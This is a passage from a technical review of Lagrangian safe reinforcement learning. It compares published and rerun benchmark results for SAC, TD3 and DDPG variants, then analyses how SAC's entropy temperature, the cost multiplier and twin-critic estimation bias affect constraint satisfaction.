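| HalfCheetah | SAC | 11,489; 982 ± 0.3 | 2,834; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2,689; 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| Hopper | SAC | 3,538; 975 ± 2.4 | 963; 20.2 ± 28.5 | 813; 92.2 ± 77.6 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 6,040; 41 ± 50 | 5,940; 17.6 ± 6.2 | 6,107; 6.2 ± 10.1 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,035; 606 ± 337 | 2,996; 22.5 ± 17.0 | 2,770; 6.5 ± 8.9 |
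| CarGoal1 | TD3 | 36.3; 70 ± 52 | 7.3; 33.8 ± 31.0 | 27.3; 9.5 ± 12.2 |
| PointCircle1 | TD3 | 115.2; 391 ± 38 | 83.1; 7.8 ± 15.8 | 71.0; 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Both multipliers make the robots much safer. In all 60 combinations of a task and a constrained variant, the mean cost is lower than for the unconstrained parent. The highest of these 60 mean costs is 92, while unconstrained SAC has a mean cost above 870 on four of the velocity tasks.

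The reward lost to the constraint depends on the task. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag earns three quarters less reward than SAC, because the unconstrained robot runs far above the speed limit. On Humanoid, the loss is less than 2 per cent, because the unconstrained SAC policy breaks the limit in only about 41 steps per episode.

On Ant, unconstrained DDPG earned 861, less than DDPG-Lag at 1,271 and DDPG-PID at 2,078. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained runs must have ended well short of it. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the library, compares unconstrained training on the same task across three libraries. DDPG earned 309 in Tianshou and 2,655 in Stable-Baselines3, and SAC's rewards ranged from 2,405 to 6,012. The libraries use different settings, with Stable-Baselines3 setting them separately for each task and OmniSafe using one set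 for all. Even so, a difference of several hundred points between two variants need not come from the multiplier.

The PID rule has no consistent advantage over the gradient rule. Across the 30 matched pairs of gradient and PID variants, it lowered the cost in 15 and raised it in 15. On CarGoal1, it improved TD3's reward from 7.3 to 27.3 and reduced the cost from 33.8 to 9.5. On Hopper, it raised SAC's cost from 20.2 to 92.2 and lowered the reward. On HalfCheetah, it raised the cost for SAC, TD3 and DDPG from 0–10 to 21–36, without any gain in reward.

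### How often the mean cost exceeds the limit

With the gradient multiplier, 8 of the 30 mean costs are above 25 (one for SAC-Lag, three for DDPG-Lag and four for TD3-Lag). With the PID multiplier, 11 of the 30 are above 25 (three for SAC-PID and four each for DDPG-PID and TD3-PID). A difference of three in thirty could easily be due to chance.

These counts also overstate how often the algorithms fail. A perfect Lagrangian method would end with a true cost of exactly 25 wherever the limit restricts the robot, and noise would put about half of the measured means above that. A mean of 27.5, such as SAC-PID's on PointGoal1, is therefore weak evidence of failure. Means above 35 are stronger evidence, and there are two with the gradient multiplier and seven with the PID multiplier. This difference would favour the gradient multiplier if a second set of runs showed the same pattern.

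### A second set of runs

Liu and colleagues retrained SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag, SAC-PID and TD3-PID as baselines for their own method, SGPC. They used OmniSafe's code, default settings and training lengths, with a limit of 25. They trained each variant with five seeds and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes, so every mean covers 500 episodes. All eight of their tasks except PointButton1 also appear in OmniSafe's results.

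| Task and variant | OmniSafe: reward; cost | Liu and colleagues: reward; cost |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag | 2,834; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3,322; 195.3 ± 389.3 |
| Ant, TD3-Lag | 1,944; 63.3 ± 46.9 | 2,540; 20.0 ± 16.3 |
| Ant, TD3-PID | 2,410; 44.5 ± 38.4 | 1,506; 13.8 ± 20.6 |
| Hopper, SAC-Lag | 963; 20.2 ± 28.5 | 932; 17.1 ± 34.1 |
| Hopper, SAC-PID | 813; 92.2 ± 77.6 | 1,128; 34.1 ± 68.1 |
| Walker2d, SAC-Lag | 2,676; 30.7 ± 32.3 | 921; 27.1 ± 36.9 |
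| CarGoal1, TD3-Lag | 7.3; 33.8 ± 31.0 | 29.9; 27.3 ± 25.3 |
| CarGoal1, TD3-PID | 27.3; 9.5 ± 12.2 | 30.7; 25.3 ± 25.7 |

The seven shared tasks and four variants give 28 pairs of results. In each source, 11 of the 28 mean costs are above the limit, but only six combinations of task and variant exceed it in both. Two random selections of 11 from 28 would have 4.3 in common on average, so the first set of results is a weak predictor of which combinations exceed the limit in the second. Hopper is the most consistent problem and accounts for three of the six, with TD3-Lag and both PID variants above 25 in both sources.

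The large benefit of the PID rule for TD3 on CarGoal1 almost disappears in the reruns, mainly because TD3-Lag does much better in them. On Hopper, SAC's cost again rises under the PID rule, but to 34 instead of 92. The reruns and OmniSafe's results agree on whether the PID rule raises or lowers the cost in nine of the 14 comparisons between a gradient and a PID multiplier, and about seven agreements would be expected by chance. In OmniSafe's results for these tasks and variants, five PID means and two gradient means exceed 35, but in the reruns only two means do, both from gradient multipliers.

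Differences in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement on navigation. Liu and colleagues give the robot 90 distance readings for each type of object and specify the range within which objects may appear. A different sensor or layout would change the difficulty of a task without changing its name. Such differences are unlikely to explain the disagreement on HalfCheetah, which has no obstacles.

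### One run in five

SAC-Lag on HalfCheetah has a mean cost of 0.0 in one source and 195.3 in the other. The standard deviation of 389.3 suggests an explanation. Suppose that four of the five trained policies never exceed the speed limit and the fifth exceeds it in 976 of 1,000 steps. The mean is then 976/5 ≈ 195, and the standard deviation over all test episodes is

√[(4 × 195² + 781²)/5] ≈ 390.

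Both values are close to the published ones, and they match almost exactly if one policy has a cost of 974 and the other four have a cost of 0.65. Unconstrained SAC has a cost of 982 on this task, so the policy at 974 would have behaved as if there were no constraint.

This is an inference from pooled figures, but few other explanations fit them. An episode's cost must lie between 0 and 1,000. With a mean of 195.3, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(195.3 × 804.7) ≈ 396, and it reaches that maximum only if every episode costs either 0 or 1,000. The published value is 98 per cent of the maximum, so nearly all episodes must have cost close to 0 or close to 1,000. It is unlikely that all five policies alternated between the two, because HalfCheetah varies little from one episode to the next, and the unconstrained SAC policies had a standard deviation of only 0.3.

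The rewards' mean of 3,322 and standard deviation of 3,430 also match one policy earning about 10,200 and four earning about 1,600. A reward of 10,200 is close to the 11,489 of unconstrained SAC. But 1,600 is well below the 2,834 that SAC-Lag earned in OmniSafe's runs, so the four compliant policies were probably slower than they needed to be.

The two sources may not conflict. If each run has a one-in-five chance of ignoring the constraint, the probability that every run complies is 33 per cent for five runs (0.8⁵) and 51 per cent for three. A result of 0.0 ± 0.0 is therefore compatible with an algorithm that regularly produces an unsafe policy.

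A multiplier that grows too slowly could cause such an outcome. In OmniSafe's results, avoiding 982 units of cost on HalfCheetah means losing 8,655 units of reward, so λ has to reach about 8.8 before slowing down improves the penalized objective for a robot at full speed. The threshold is 3.8 for Ant and 2.7 for Hopper. Liu and colleagues list a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for λ on the velocity tasks. With Adam, whose steps are about as large as the learning rate, λ would need some 880,000 updates to reach 8.8. A robot that learns to sprint early might then keep sprinting for most of a run, while one that learns more slowly would meet a sufficient penalty sooner. This would explain why policies end up at opposite extremes, but nobody has tested it here.

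### What the spread reveals about the other results

More generally, if one of n policies or episodes has cost x and the others have none, the mean is x/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1) times the mean, or twice the mean when n = 5.

Both SAC results on Hopper in the reruns have this ratio. SAC-Lag's 17.1 ± 34.1 would fit one policy with a cost of about 86 and four with zero cost, and SAC-PID's 34.1 ± 68.1 would fit one at about 170 and four at zero. If so, the PID rule's apparent disadvantage comes from comparing one bad run with another. SAC-Lag's mean is within the limit, although one of its five policies would have a cost more than three times the limit.

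OmniSafe's figures suggest even smaller samples. An episode's cost on the velocity tasks is a whole number of steps, so an average over 30 episodes must be a multiple of 1/30. Allowing for rounding, all the constrained algorithms' mean costs on the five velocity tasks other than Humanoid are such multiples. Thirty episodes could be three runs with ten tests each. DDPG-Lag's cost on Hopper (15.00 ± 21.21) and SAC-Lag's on Swimmer (22.70 ± 32.10) support this, because in both the standard deviation is √2 times the mean, as expected if one of three policies incurs all the cost.

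On the navigation tasks, all but one of the constrained means are multiples of 1/6, which suggests six test episodes. SAC-PID's cost on CarGoal1, 6.67 ± 14.91, exactly matches one episode with a cost of 40 and five with none. These sample sizes are also inferred. If there were six episodes, TD3-Lag's cost of 33.8 on CarGoal1 has a standard error of about 14, so it is not clearly above the limit. If there were three runs, SAC-PID's 92.2 on Hopper has a standard error of about 55, assuming most of the spread comes from differences between runs.

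So few runs can show that a multiplier cuts a sprinting robot's cost from over 900 to a few dozen, because that effect is much larger than the noise, but they can't rank the PID rule against the gradient rule, or SAC against TD3, when the differences are 10 or 20 units. Liu and colleagues' 100 test episodes per policy measure each policy well, but they do not replace additional training runs, because all 100 test the same trained networks.

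Someone who wants to use one of these algorithms will usually deploy a single policy, so the number of runs that end within the limit and the cost of the worst run would be more useful than a pooled mean. If four of the five HalfCheetah policies are safe and one sprints all the time, none of them has a cost near the mean of 195. A few test episodes would be enough to identify and discard the unsafe policy.

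However, both sets of results give only the test cost of finished policies, so a run with a final cost of zero may have broken the limit in hundreds of thousands of training steps.

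## SAC's entropy bonus and the safety penalty

SAC-Lag samples actions at random from its policy during training, but experimenters usually test it with the mean action, so the same network can have different training and test costs. The amount of randomness also changes during training because SAC-Lag adjusts both the temperature α and the multiplier λ, whereas DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag have only λ.

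### Two constraints and two weights

Haarnoja and colleagues derive the automatic temperature from a constrained problem much like a CMDP, in which the agent maximises reward while its average entropy stays at or above a target H₀. The temperature α is the multiplier of that constraint. SAC-Lag adds the cost limit, so it has to

maximise E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ d and E[−log π(a|s)] ≥ H₀,

where Q_r here leaves out the entropy bonus. With plain gradient steps, the rule for α has the same form as the familiar one for λ:

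α ← max(0, α + η_α(H₀ − E[−log π(a|s)]))

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(E[Q_c] − d)).

The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target.

Updates to α and λ can drive each other up. A higher λ magnifies the differences in cost between actions, so the actor concentrates on low-cost actions. Entropy then falls below H₀, so α rises and spreads the actions out again. Where random deviations raise the cost, for instance beside a hazard, this wider spread makes λ rise in turn. The reward keeps a weight of 1 throughout, so its relative weight in the actor's loss shrinks. Dividing that loss by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe does, doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks all three terms equally.

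### A one-step illustration

A problem with a single decision shows the size of these effects. It is an illustration, not an experiment. The policy draws an action a from a Gaussian distribution N(μ, σ²), the reward is a, the cost is a², and the expected cost must not exceed d. The expected reward is then μ and the expected cost is μ² + σ². For given weights, the best policy maximises

μ + (α/2) log(2πeσ²) − λ(μ² + σ² − d),

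where the middle term is α times the entropy of the Gaussian. Setting the derivatives with respect to μ and σ² to zero gives

μ = 1/(2λ) and σ² = α/(2λ).

The multiplier settles where μ² + σ² = d, which means

λ = (α + √(α² + 4d))/(4d).

When d = 1 and there is no entropy bonus (α = 0), the policy always chooses a = 1, and λ is 0.5. With α = 1, the mean action falls to 0.618, the variance rises to 0.618, and λ rises to 0.809. Randomness then accounts for 62 per cent of the permitted cost, and the reward is 38 per cent lower.

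SAC-Lag normally fixes the entropy and lets α adjust. In this example, a target entropy is the same as a target variance, s. The remaining budget for the mean is d − s, so μ = √(d − s), and the weights become

λ = 1/(2√(d − s)) and α = s/√(d − s).

For d = 1, this gives:

| Target variance s | Reward μ | λ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 2.85 |
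| 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 9.90 |

Both weights grow without bound as s approaches d. At s = d, the only policy that satisfies both constraints has a mean of zero and leaves no slack, so Slater's condition fails.

The example also shows how a disturbance to one weight can spread to the other. Suppose s = 0.5, so both weights start at 0.71, and a few unlucky episodes double λ to 1.41. The variance drops to 0.25, which makes the entropy too low, so α doubles to raise it. Meanwhile the cost has fallen well below the limit, so λ returns to 0.71. If α is still at the value that suited the larger λ, the variance is now 1.0 and the cost is 1.5, which is 50% above the limit.

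### When the entropy target and the cost limit conflict

If s is larger than d, no policy can meet both the cost limit and the entropy target. A different shape of distribution would not help, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean square. In that case both weights rise forever, and the relative speed of their updates determines which constraint the policy violates more. With d = 1, s = 2 and equal step sizes in the rules above, the variance settles at about 1.13, so the policy is over the cost limit and under the entropy target.

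*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023) describes a common implementation that adjusts the logarithm of the temperature α rather than α itself, which keeps α positive. α can then grow exponentially, while λ still grows by steady amounts. In the example, the entropy target overrides the cost limit, and the cost approaches 2, twice the limit. A user would see λ keep climbing while the cost stays too high, and might wrongly conclude that λ's learning rate is too low.

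How likely such a conflict is depends on the task. The usual entropy target is −1 per action dimension, with each action scaled to lie between −1 and 1. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) A Gaussian with an entropy of −1 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is less than a twentieth of the full range. A robot that has to stay below a speed limit can probably tolerate this much randomness by moving slowly, but one that has to pass between two hazards may not be able to.

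The one-step example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it has a single state, whereas SAC sets a target for the average entropy over many states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose an average so that the policy can be precise where precision matters. Suppose that half the states are open ground, where any action is safe. If the policy acts completely at random there, its entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 per dimension. The entropy in the other half can then fall to −2.69 while the average stays at −1, so the standard deviation there can be 0.016 instead of 0.09.

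SAC implementations average the policy's entropy over states from the replay buffer. A policy can meet the entropy target by acting randomly in old states that it no longer visits, or it may have to act more randomly near hazards because the buffer contains many old states that require precise actions. The same mismatch between replayed and current states affects a Lagrange multiplier updated from the buffer.

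### A high temperature defeats a fixed penalty

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study the related case of an agent that must never enter certain failure states. Some states are not failures themselves but lead to failure whatever the agent does, like a car that is too close to a wall to brake. An action is unsafe if it takes the agent from a state where failure is still avoidable to one where it is not. They replace the ban on failure with a fixed penalty p and maximise

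reward + α × entropy − p × discounted failures.

With SAC's entropy bonus, no finite penalty gives exactly the same solution as a ban on unsafe actions. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's long-term value, including future entropy and penalties, and α is the weight on the entropy bonus. Even an action with very low value therefore keeps some probability. Without the bonus, a large enough finite penalty gives exactly the same solution as the ban.

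The main theorem covers problems with deterministic transitions and finitely many states and actions. For any α > 0 and any small tolerances δ and ε, there is a threshold p* such that, under every penalty above p*, the best policy gives each unsafe action a probability of at most δ. Its probabilities for the safe actions are also within ε of those of the best policy under a strict ban on unsafe actions.

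The formula for the probabilities also shows why the penalty has to grow with the temperature α. If an unsafe action is worth 5 less than a safe one, it is exp(−5/α) times as likely to be chosen. This ratio is 0.007 at α = 1, 0.37 at α = 5 and 0.90 at α = 50. To keep it at 0.01, the difference in value must be 4.6α.

Massiani and colleagues demonstrate this on a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target or falls. They first put a fence around the cliff, which removes the unsafe actions. A state beside the fence then offers three actions instead of four, so the highest possible entropy there is log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of log 4 ≈ 1.39. An agent rewarded for entropy therefore keeps away from the fence, and its detour widens as the temperature increases.

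The next experiment replaced the fence with a penalty for falling. With the other held fixed, raising the penalty made the policy safer and raising the temperature made it less safe. A high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty. A fallen agent stays in the cliff but can still choose among four actions with the same result, so it keeps collecting the full entropy bonus. It also stops incurring the cost of 1 per move.

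The required penalty also depends on how soon the agent receives it. If failure comes 20 steps after the action that caused it and γ = 0.95, discounting reduces the penalty to 36 per cent, so it must be 2.8 times as large to have the same effect on that action as an immediate one. Delay matters less for speed limits, because the robot is penalised while it is speeding.

### Whether a learned multiplier escapes this result

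In principle, a learned multiplier avoids this problem. If a higher temperature pushes the average cost above the limit, λ rises until the cost comes back down. In the one-step example with d = 1, a fixed λ of 0.5 gives a cost of 1 + α, which is 2 at α = 1 and 11 at α = 10. A learned multiplier holds the cost at 1 by rising to 0.81 at α = 1 and 5.05 at α = 10. At high temperatures, it grows roughly in proportion to α, as the penalty in the cliff example must.

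The escape requires an accurate cost estimate and a policy that can satisfy both the entropy target and the cost limit. The multiplier λ also has to keep up with α. Ikemoto and Ushio train both with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.0003 for α and 0.00001 for λ, so α can change about 30 times as fast. Finally, λ must be free to rise. OmniSafe offers an optional upper bound on λ, and once λ reaches it, the multiplier becomes a fixed penalty again. In the example, a bound of 1 holds the cost at the limit only up to α = 1.5.

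A cost limit of zero causes another problem: the multiplier never stops rising if any actions can lead to a violation. The random policy gives every region of the action space some probability, so its expected cost stays above zero. With a positive limit the multiplier can settle, but only the average cost stays within the limit, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the theorem.

### Entropy during training and noise afterwards

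A policy's randomness uses up part of the cost budget during training, so deploying only the mean action can leave a safety margin. In the one-step example, training at α = 1 moves the mean action from 1 to 0.618. The expected cost of the deployed mean then stays within the limit under external noise with a variance of up to 0.618, whereas any noise puts a policy trained at α = 0 over the limit.

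Massiani and colleagues tested this effect with SAC on two simulated robots, using a fixed temperature and a fixed penalty in each run. In the first task, a pendulum starts upright and earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees. Tilting past 90 degrees is a failure and incurs a penalty of 90. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum at 40 degrees, so leaning towards that angle brings it closer to an unavoidable fall. In the second task, Hopper must move forward while staying within a range of healthy postures. The paper lists the penalty for this task as 500 in the experiment's description but 300 in the settings.

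They trained 25 policies at each temperature without external noise, then ran each policy for 100 test episodes. In the tests, the robot took the policy's most likely action plus uniform noise between −ε and ε. The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure. At ε = 2 for the pendulum and ε = 1 for Hopper, the noise can be as large as the strongest action available.

| α | Pendulum, ε = 1 | Pendulum, ε = 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 1 |
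|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The effect on the pendulum is large because policies trained at higher temperatures hold it closer to upright. The Hopper results are less regular. Without noise, the highest of the four temperatures had the lowest success rate, and results varied widely between training runs. Some robots trained at high temperatures had learned to stand still, which avoids falling but does not perform the task. Reward fell on both tasks as α rose.

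These results do not contradict the cliff experiment, because the SAC runs ended an episode at the first failure. A robot that fell lost the entropy bonus it could have collected afterwards, and this loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with α. Speeding in Safety-Gymnasium does not end an episode, so a speeding robot keeps collecting the bonus, as the agent in the cliff experiment does. A high fixed temperature could therefore be more dangerous in Safety-Gymnasium than the Hopper results suggest.

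### Sampled actions and mean actions

Haarnoja and colleagues also tested SAC with its mean action after training it with sampled actions. SAC-Lag therefore has the same gap between training and test that DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag have because of their exploration noise. In the one-step example at α = 1, sampled actions have an expected cost of 1.0, which is the limit, while the mean action has a cost of 0.38. The algorithm would look too cautious in the test, even though it had used the whole budget in training.

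The difference can be larger for costs that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If a robot's speed depended only on its current action plus Gaussian noise, its mean speed would have to stay 1.96 standard deviations below the threshold to keep violations within the permitted 2.5 per cent of steps. The sampled policy would then incur a cost of 25 per episode and the mean policy none. A real robot's inertia averages out some of the noise, so the difference should be smaller.

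The mean action can also be worse than the sampled ones. Suppose steering actions between −0.1 and 0.1 hit a pillar straight ahead, and the policy samples from N(0, 1). The mean action, 0, always hits the pillar, but only 8 per cent of the sampled actions do.

Massiani and colleagues prove that the most likely action is safe if the penalty is high enough. With four actions, for example, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25 per cent, so once the penalty pushes every unsafe action below 25 per cent, none of them can be the most likely. The argument doesn't carry over directly to continuous actions, because a narrow dangerous range can contain the peak of the distribution and still have little total probability. SAC-Lag therefore needs to be tested both with sampled actions, to check whether λ is working, and with the mean action, to check the policy that the robot will use.

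### An entropy floor that acts as a target

The entropy constraint is formally a minimum, so a policy's entropy may exceed H₀. But Kobayashi points out that the usual update lowers α whenever entropy exceeds H₀, so entropy settles at H₀ as though the constraint were an equality. In his simulations, the average entropy under standard SAC stayed close to −1 per action dimension.

Haarnoja and colleagues expected entropy to settle at the minimum, so this is not a mistake in the optimisation. When the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy always maximises reward, so any required randomness usually lowers reward and there is no reason to have more than necessary. Kobayashi objects that users choose SAC for the robustness of highly random policies, which a minimum-entropy solution does not fully provide.

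A cost limit weakens the argument that the entropy constraint is tight, because the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, like the coin-tossing policy of the agent that moves among three places. If such a policy's entropy is already above the minimum H₀, α should fall to zero, and the reward and cost alone then determine how random the policy is.

Kobayashi replaces the fixed target with H₀ + Δ(s), where a neural network learns the extra entropy Δ(s) ≥ 0 for each state. If the policy's entropy is far from this target, training adjusts Δ to narrow the gap. If it is close, training slowly reduces Δ in case less entropy is enough.

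He compared the new rule with standard SAC on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant in two simulators, with 24 training runs per condition. During testing, he replaced 5 per cent of Hopper's actions and 20 per cent of the other robots' actions with small random ones. The new rule increased entropy, produced smaller actions and generally kept more of the reward under these disturbances. Without them, it sometimes did worse than standard SAC, most clearly on HalfCheetah in the MuJoCo simulator. Lowering the minimum entropy to about −1.3 per dimension reduced that shortfall.

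A test on a real robot arm with five joints gave less certain results. When a person moved the arm by hand, the average return was 19.5 with the new rule and 6.6 with standard SAC, but the standard deviations were 51 and 72.

None of these experiments included a cost limit. In SAC-Lag, the additional entropy could use up more of the cost budget, as in the one-step example, where raising the variance from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the reward by more than half. A version that varies by state might avoid this by adding entropy only where random actions are harmless, but Kobayashi's rule for Δ does not take cost into account. Lowering H₀ can resolve a conflict between H₀ and the cost limit, but Kobayashi's rule can't, because Δ only raises the target.

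### Evidence from algorithms that train both weights

There is little direct evidence on how SAC's entropy bonus interacts with the safety penalty. Massiani and colleagues fix both the entropy weight α and the penalty weight λ, and Kobayashi's method has no λ. Two other studies adjust both weights during training, but neither varies the entropy target under a cost limit and records how α, λ and the cost respond.

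Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, argue that a maximum-entropy policy makes the oscillation of Lagrangian methods worse. The entropy bonus spreads the policy over many actions, while their constraint pulls it towards the actions in a set of demonstrations. They therefore include the entropy bonus in the constraint term as well. Their agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole while avoiding forbidden areas, which it learns about only from the demonstrations. It averaged 0.09 violations per game, against 1.99 for unconstrained SAC.

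However, the ablation experiments do not test the claim that entropy makes the multiplier oscillate, because they hold the multiplier λ constant at 1.05. One variant includes entropy in the constraint term and the other does not. Both satisfied the constraints less well than the full method, which supports learning the multiplier.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect less oscillation. An entropy bonus turns abrupt flips between policies, like those in the coin-tossing example, into gradual changes. Lu and colleagues rely on such a bonus in their proof that the final policy converges, although they do not tune its weight towards an entropy target. And if the policy adapted fully after every tiny change in α and λ, both updates would descend the same convex dual function and could not keep oscillating. Sustained oscillation therefore requires delays, large steps or estimation errors,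 all of which are common in deep reinforcement learning.

Ikemoto and Ushio compared SAC-Lag with DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag, which have no temperature, on a task where a wheeled robot must keep returning to two regions. The constraint reward is −1 at each step where the robot has not visited both regions recently enough, and practically 0 otherwise. Its discounted sum had to be at least −40, which allows about 51 such steps at the start if none follow. The first phase of training covered only the constraint, and all three algorithms improved their main reward in the second. TD3-Lag and SAC-Lag met the threshold over ten runs each, but DDPG-Lag stayed far below it.

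TD3-Lag succeeded without a learned temperature, so one was not necessary on this task. Ikemoto and Ushio attribute the difference between TD3-Lag and DDPG-Lag to twin critics. When they removed the twin critics from SAC-Lag, it came close to the threshold in the first phase but got worse in the second, despite keeping its entropy bonus. Their constraint is a minimum on a reward, so this result does not show that taking the smaller of two estimates is safe for a cost.

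They also found that λ grew large when the robot rarely satisfied the constraint while exploring, until the actor was in effect training on the constraint alone. Under the update rules, α should also have risen if the policy became too narrow. Their performance measures are the reward, the constraint reward and the success rate, which do not show whether α rose.

TD3-Lag avoids the feedback between two weights, but its exploration noise still adds to the cost. Suppose the noise has variance s in the one-step example. If λ responds to the cost of training episodes, the mean action is again √(d − s) and λ is again 1/(2√(d − s)), so λ still diverges if the noise is too large. If λ instead responds to a cost critic that evaluates the noiseless actor, the mean action is √d, the test cost is exactly d, and the training cost is d + s. However, the designer can reduce s directly, and TD3-Lag has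 no temperature that would rise to restore it.

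## Overestimation, twin critics and rewards of mixed sign

Whenever an algorithm picks the action with the best estimate, a statistical bias arises. Because of this bias, using the smaller of two estimates is cautious for a reward but risky for a cost.

### Why the best estimate is usually too good

Suppose a state offers ten actions that are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because actions with large positive errors tend to win the comparison. An agent that picks the winner and trusts its estimate expects 1.54 more than it will get. With two actions the bias is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. *MinMaxMin Q-learning* (2024) gives the general inequality:

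E[max(Q(s, a) + ε)] ≥ max Q(s, a),

where ε is an error that averages zero and both maxima run over the actions.

The bias shrinks as the difference between the actions' true values grows. If one of two actions is truly better by 1, the estimate of the chosen action is too high by 0.44 on average. If it is better by 3, the bias falls to 0.06.

The bias reverses sign for costs because the agent looks for the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten independent standard normal errors averages −1.54, so the agent expects less cost than it will incur.

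DDPG, TD3 and SAC don't compare a list of actions. They adjust the actor in small steps along the slope of the critic. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an argument from the original TD3 paper to this case. Let π be the policy after a small step that lowers the true cost Q_c, and π̂ the policy after an equally small step that lowers the estimate Q̂_c. Then, on average over states,

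Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π̂).

The first inequality holds because, of all steps of that size, the one to π̂ lowers the estimate most. The last holds because the step to π lowers the true cost most. The middle inequality is an assumption that the estimate at π does not already exceed the true cost there. The argument therefore explains why underestimation persists as the policy changes, but not how it starts.

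Bootstrapping can then enlarge a small bias. If selection lowers the next state's estimate by b at every update and in every state, the total bias is γb/(1 − γ), or 99b for γ = 0.99. A bias of 0.01 per step would add up to about 1, which is 40 per cent of a discounted limit of 2.5. Real errors are less uniform, so this figure is pessimistic.

### How λ divides the bias between reward and cost

The actor in a Lagrangian method maximises Q_r − λQ_c, so it favours actions whose reward is overestimated and actions whose cost is underestimated. Suppose again that ten actions are equally good, and that both critics have independent standard normal errors. On average, the chosen action's reward estimate is too high by 1.54/√(1 + λ²), and its cost estimate is too low by 1.54λ/√(1 + λ²).

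| λ | Average error in reward | Average error in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.54 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.09 | −1.09 |
| 3 | +0.49 | −1.46 |
| 9 | +0.17 | −1.53 |

At λ = 0 the actor ignores cost, so it does not select for errors in the cost critic. As λ rises, the errors it selects for come almost entirely from the cost critic. A constraint violation that raises λ therefore also makes the cost estimates of the chosen actions less reliable.

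### Twin critics for reward and for cost

*WD3* (2020) derives that if two critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the smaller of their estimates is too low by σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ on average (π here is the number). The larger estimate is too high by the same amount. Critics trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, it is only 0.28σ.

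The next table combines this bias with the effect of choosing among ten equally good actions. For reward, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and for cost, the one with the lowest.

| Estimate of each action | Bias of the chosen reward | Bias of the chosen cost |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | +1.54 | −1.54 |
| Mean of two critics | +1.09 | −1.09 |
| Smaller of two | +0.67 | −1.87 |
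| Larger of two | +1.87 | −0.67 |

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does, reduces the overestimation of reward by more than half but increases the underestimation of cost by about a fifth. The equivalent rule for costs is to take the maximum.

None of these rules removes the bias exactly, because the right correction depends on how strongly the actor selects for error, which changes during training. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) trained critics with the twin minimum on standard control tasks and compared their estimates with actual values. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later, once the agent was exploring more widely and the variance of the estimates had grown.

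Underestimating reward is relatively harmless because the actor avoids actions that look bad, so the error spreads less. Underestimating cost is worse because the actor favors the underestimated actions. If both cost critics use the smaller of their two predictions in the target, each update lowers the target again. With independent errors of only σ = 0.01, the bias accumulates to about −0.56 on the discounted scale, or 5.6 speeding steps per 1,000-step episode. A multiplier that responds to this estimate would hold the robot at about 31 speeding steps instead of 25.

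### What published implementations do

OmniSafe and Liu et al. use a single cost critic, so its estimates are not lowered by taking the minimum of two critics, but they still have the bias from selection.

FSRL's SAC-Lag code imports a double-critic network, and the library's shared Lagrangian code assigns a multiplier to each critic after the first. A double critic written for rewards usually returns the minimum of its two estimates, so users of such a library have reason to check how it combines a pair of cost critics.

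Some methods train several cost critics and use the mean of their estimates plus k standard deviations. Wu and colleagues do this in an off-policy method, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does it in offline learning, where the agent trains only on a fixed dataset. With two critics, the standard deviation is half the difference between their estimates, so k = 1 gives the larger estimate, k = 0 the mean and k = −1 the smaller one. Values of k between these give intermediate estimates.

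Overestimating the cost is also a problem. When the policy doesn't select for errors in the cost estimates, as when λ is zero, the larger of two estimates is too high by 0.56σ on average. If λ depends on that estimate, λ starts to rise too early, and the robot gives up reward it could have kept.

### When one reward contains gains and penalties

Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a failure related to the bias of cost critics before other work measured that bias directly. They used no constraint and trained agents on "mixed-sign" rewards, the sum of a positive term for progress on the task and a negative term for each contact with an obstacle. A Lagrangian actor faces the same problem while λ stays fixed.

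One argument is that maximising Q overestimates it, twin critics lower the estimate, and the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. The remaining error then affects the positive and negative terms of a mixed-sign reward unequally. Replay may make this worse, because agents tend to overemphasise what they learned early in training. For example, an inexperienced robot might find it easy to avoid obstacles by hardly moving, and later experience may not correct this.

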